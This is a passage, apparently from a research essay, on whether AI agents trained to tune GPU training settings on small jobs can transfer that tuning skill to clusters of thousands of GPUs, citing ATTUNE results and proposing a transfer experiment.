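The skill of finding fast training settings can carry over to a larger cluster even if the settings themselves do not. An engineer who moves from 64 GPUs to 6,000 measures again instead of assuming the old settings are still the best, and an agent could do the same. Twelve tests of 16.5 minutes on 6,144 GPUs would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of what Beam's pretraining used. A 1% speedup would save more than that. Searching on the full cluster is therefore practical for a job of this size, although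 running reinforcement learning there is not.

Training on small jobs would then have to teach methods rather than settings. Reading a profile, retrying a promising layout after it runs out of memory, and rechecking old conclusions when the bottleneck changes are useful on a cluster of any size. ATTUNE gives some evidence that methods carry over between models. Its written instructions and catalog came from earlier jobs, and without them the agent needed up to 2.3 times as many GPU-hours to find a 20% gain on models it had not seen. However, those tests ran on eight GPUs, and the knowledge was in text the agent could read, not in its weights.

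Agents trained on small jobs could also learn habits that fail on large ones. When Fan and colleagues checked ATTUNE's catalog, they found that several lessons held only for the workload that had produced them. An agent trained on single servers might similarly learn that communication between GPUs takes little time and that every GPU is equally fast. Including some multi-server jobs, with congestion and deliberately slowed GPUs, would give it a chance to learn otherwise at a moderate cost.

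An experiment could test separately whether an agent's skill and its recipes transfer to larger clusters. A laboratory would train an agent on jobs with up to 64 GPUs, then give it and an untrained copy the same budget to tune an unfamiliar job on 1,024. Comparing their recipes would show whether the skill had carried over. The laboratory would also run the best 64-GPU recipe for the same model on the larger cluster, changing only the number of model copies, to measure how much of the recipe's gain remained without further tuning.
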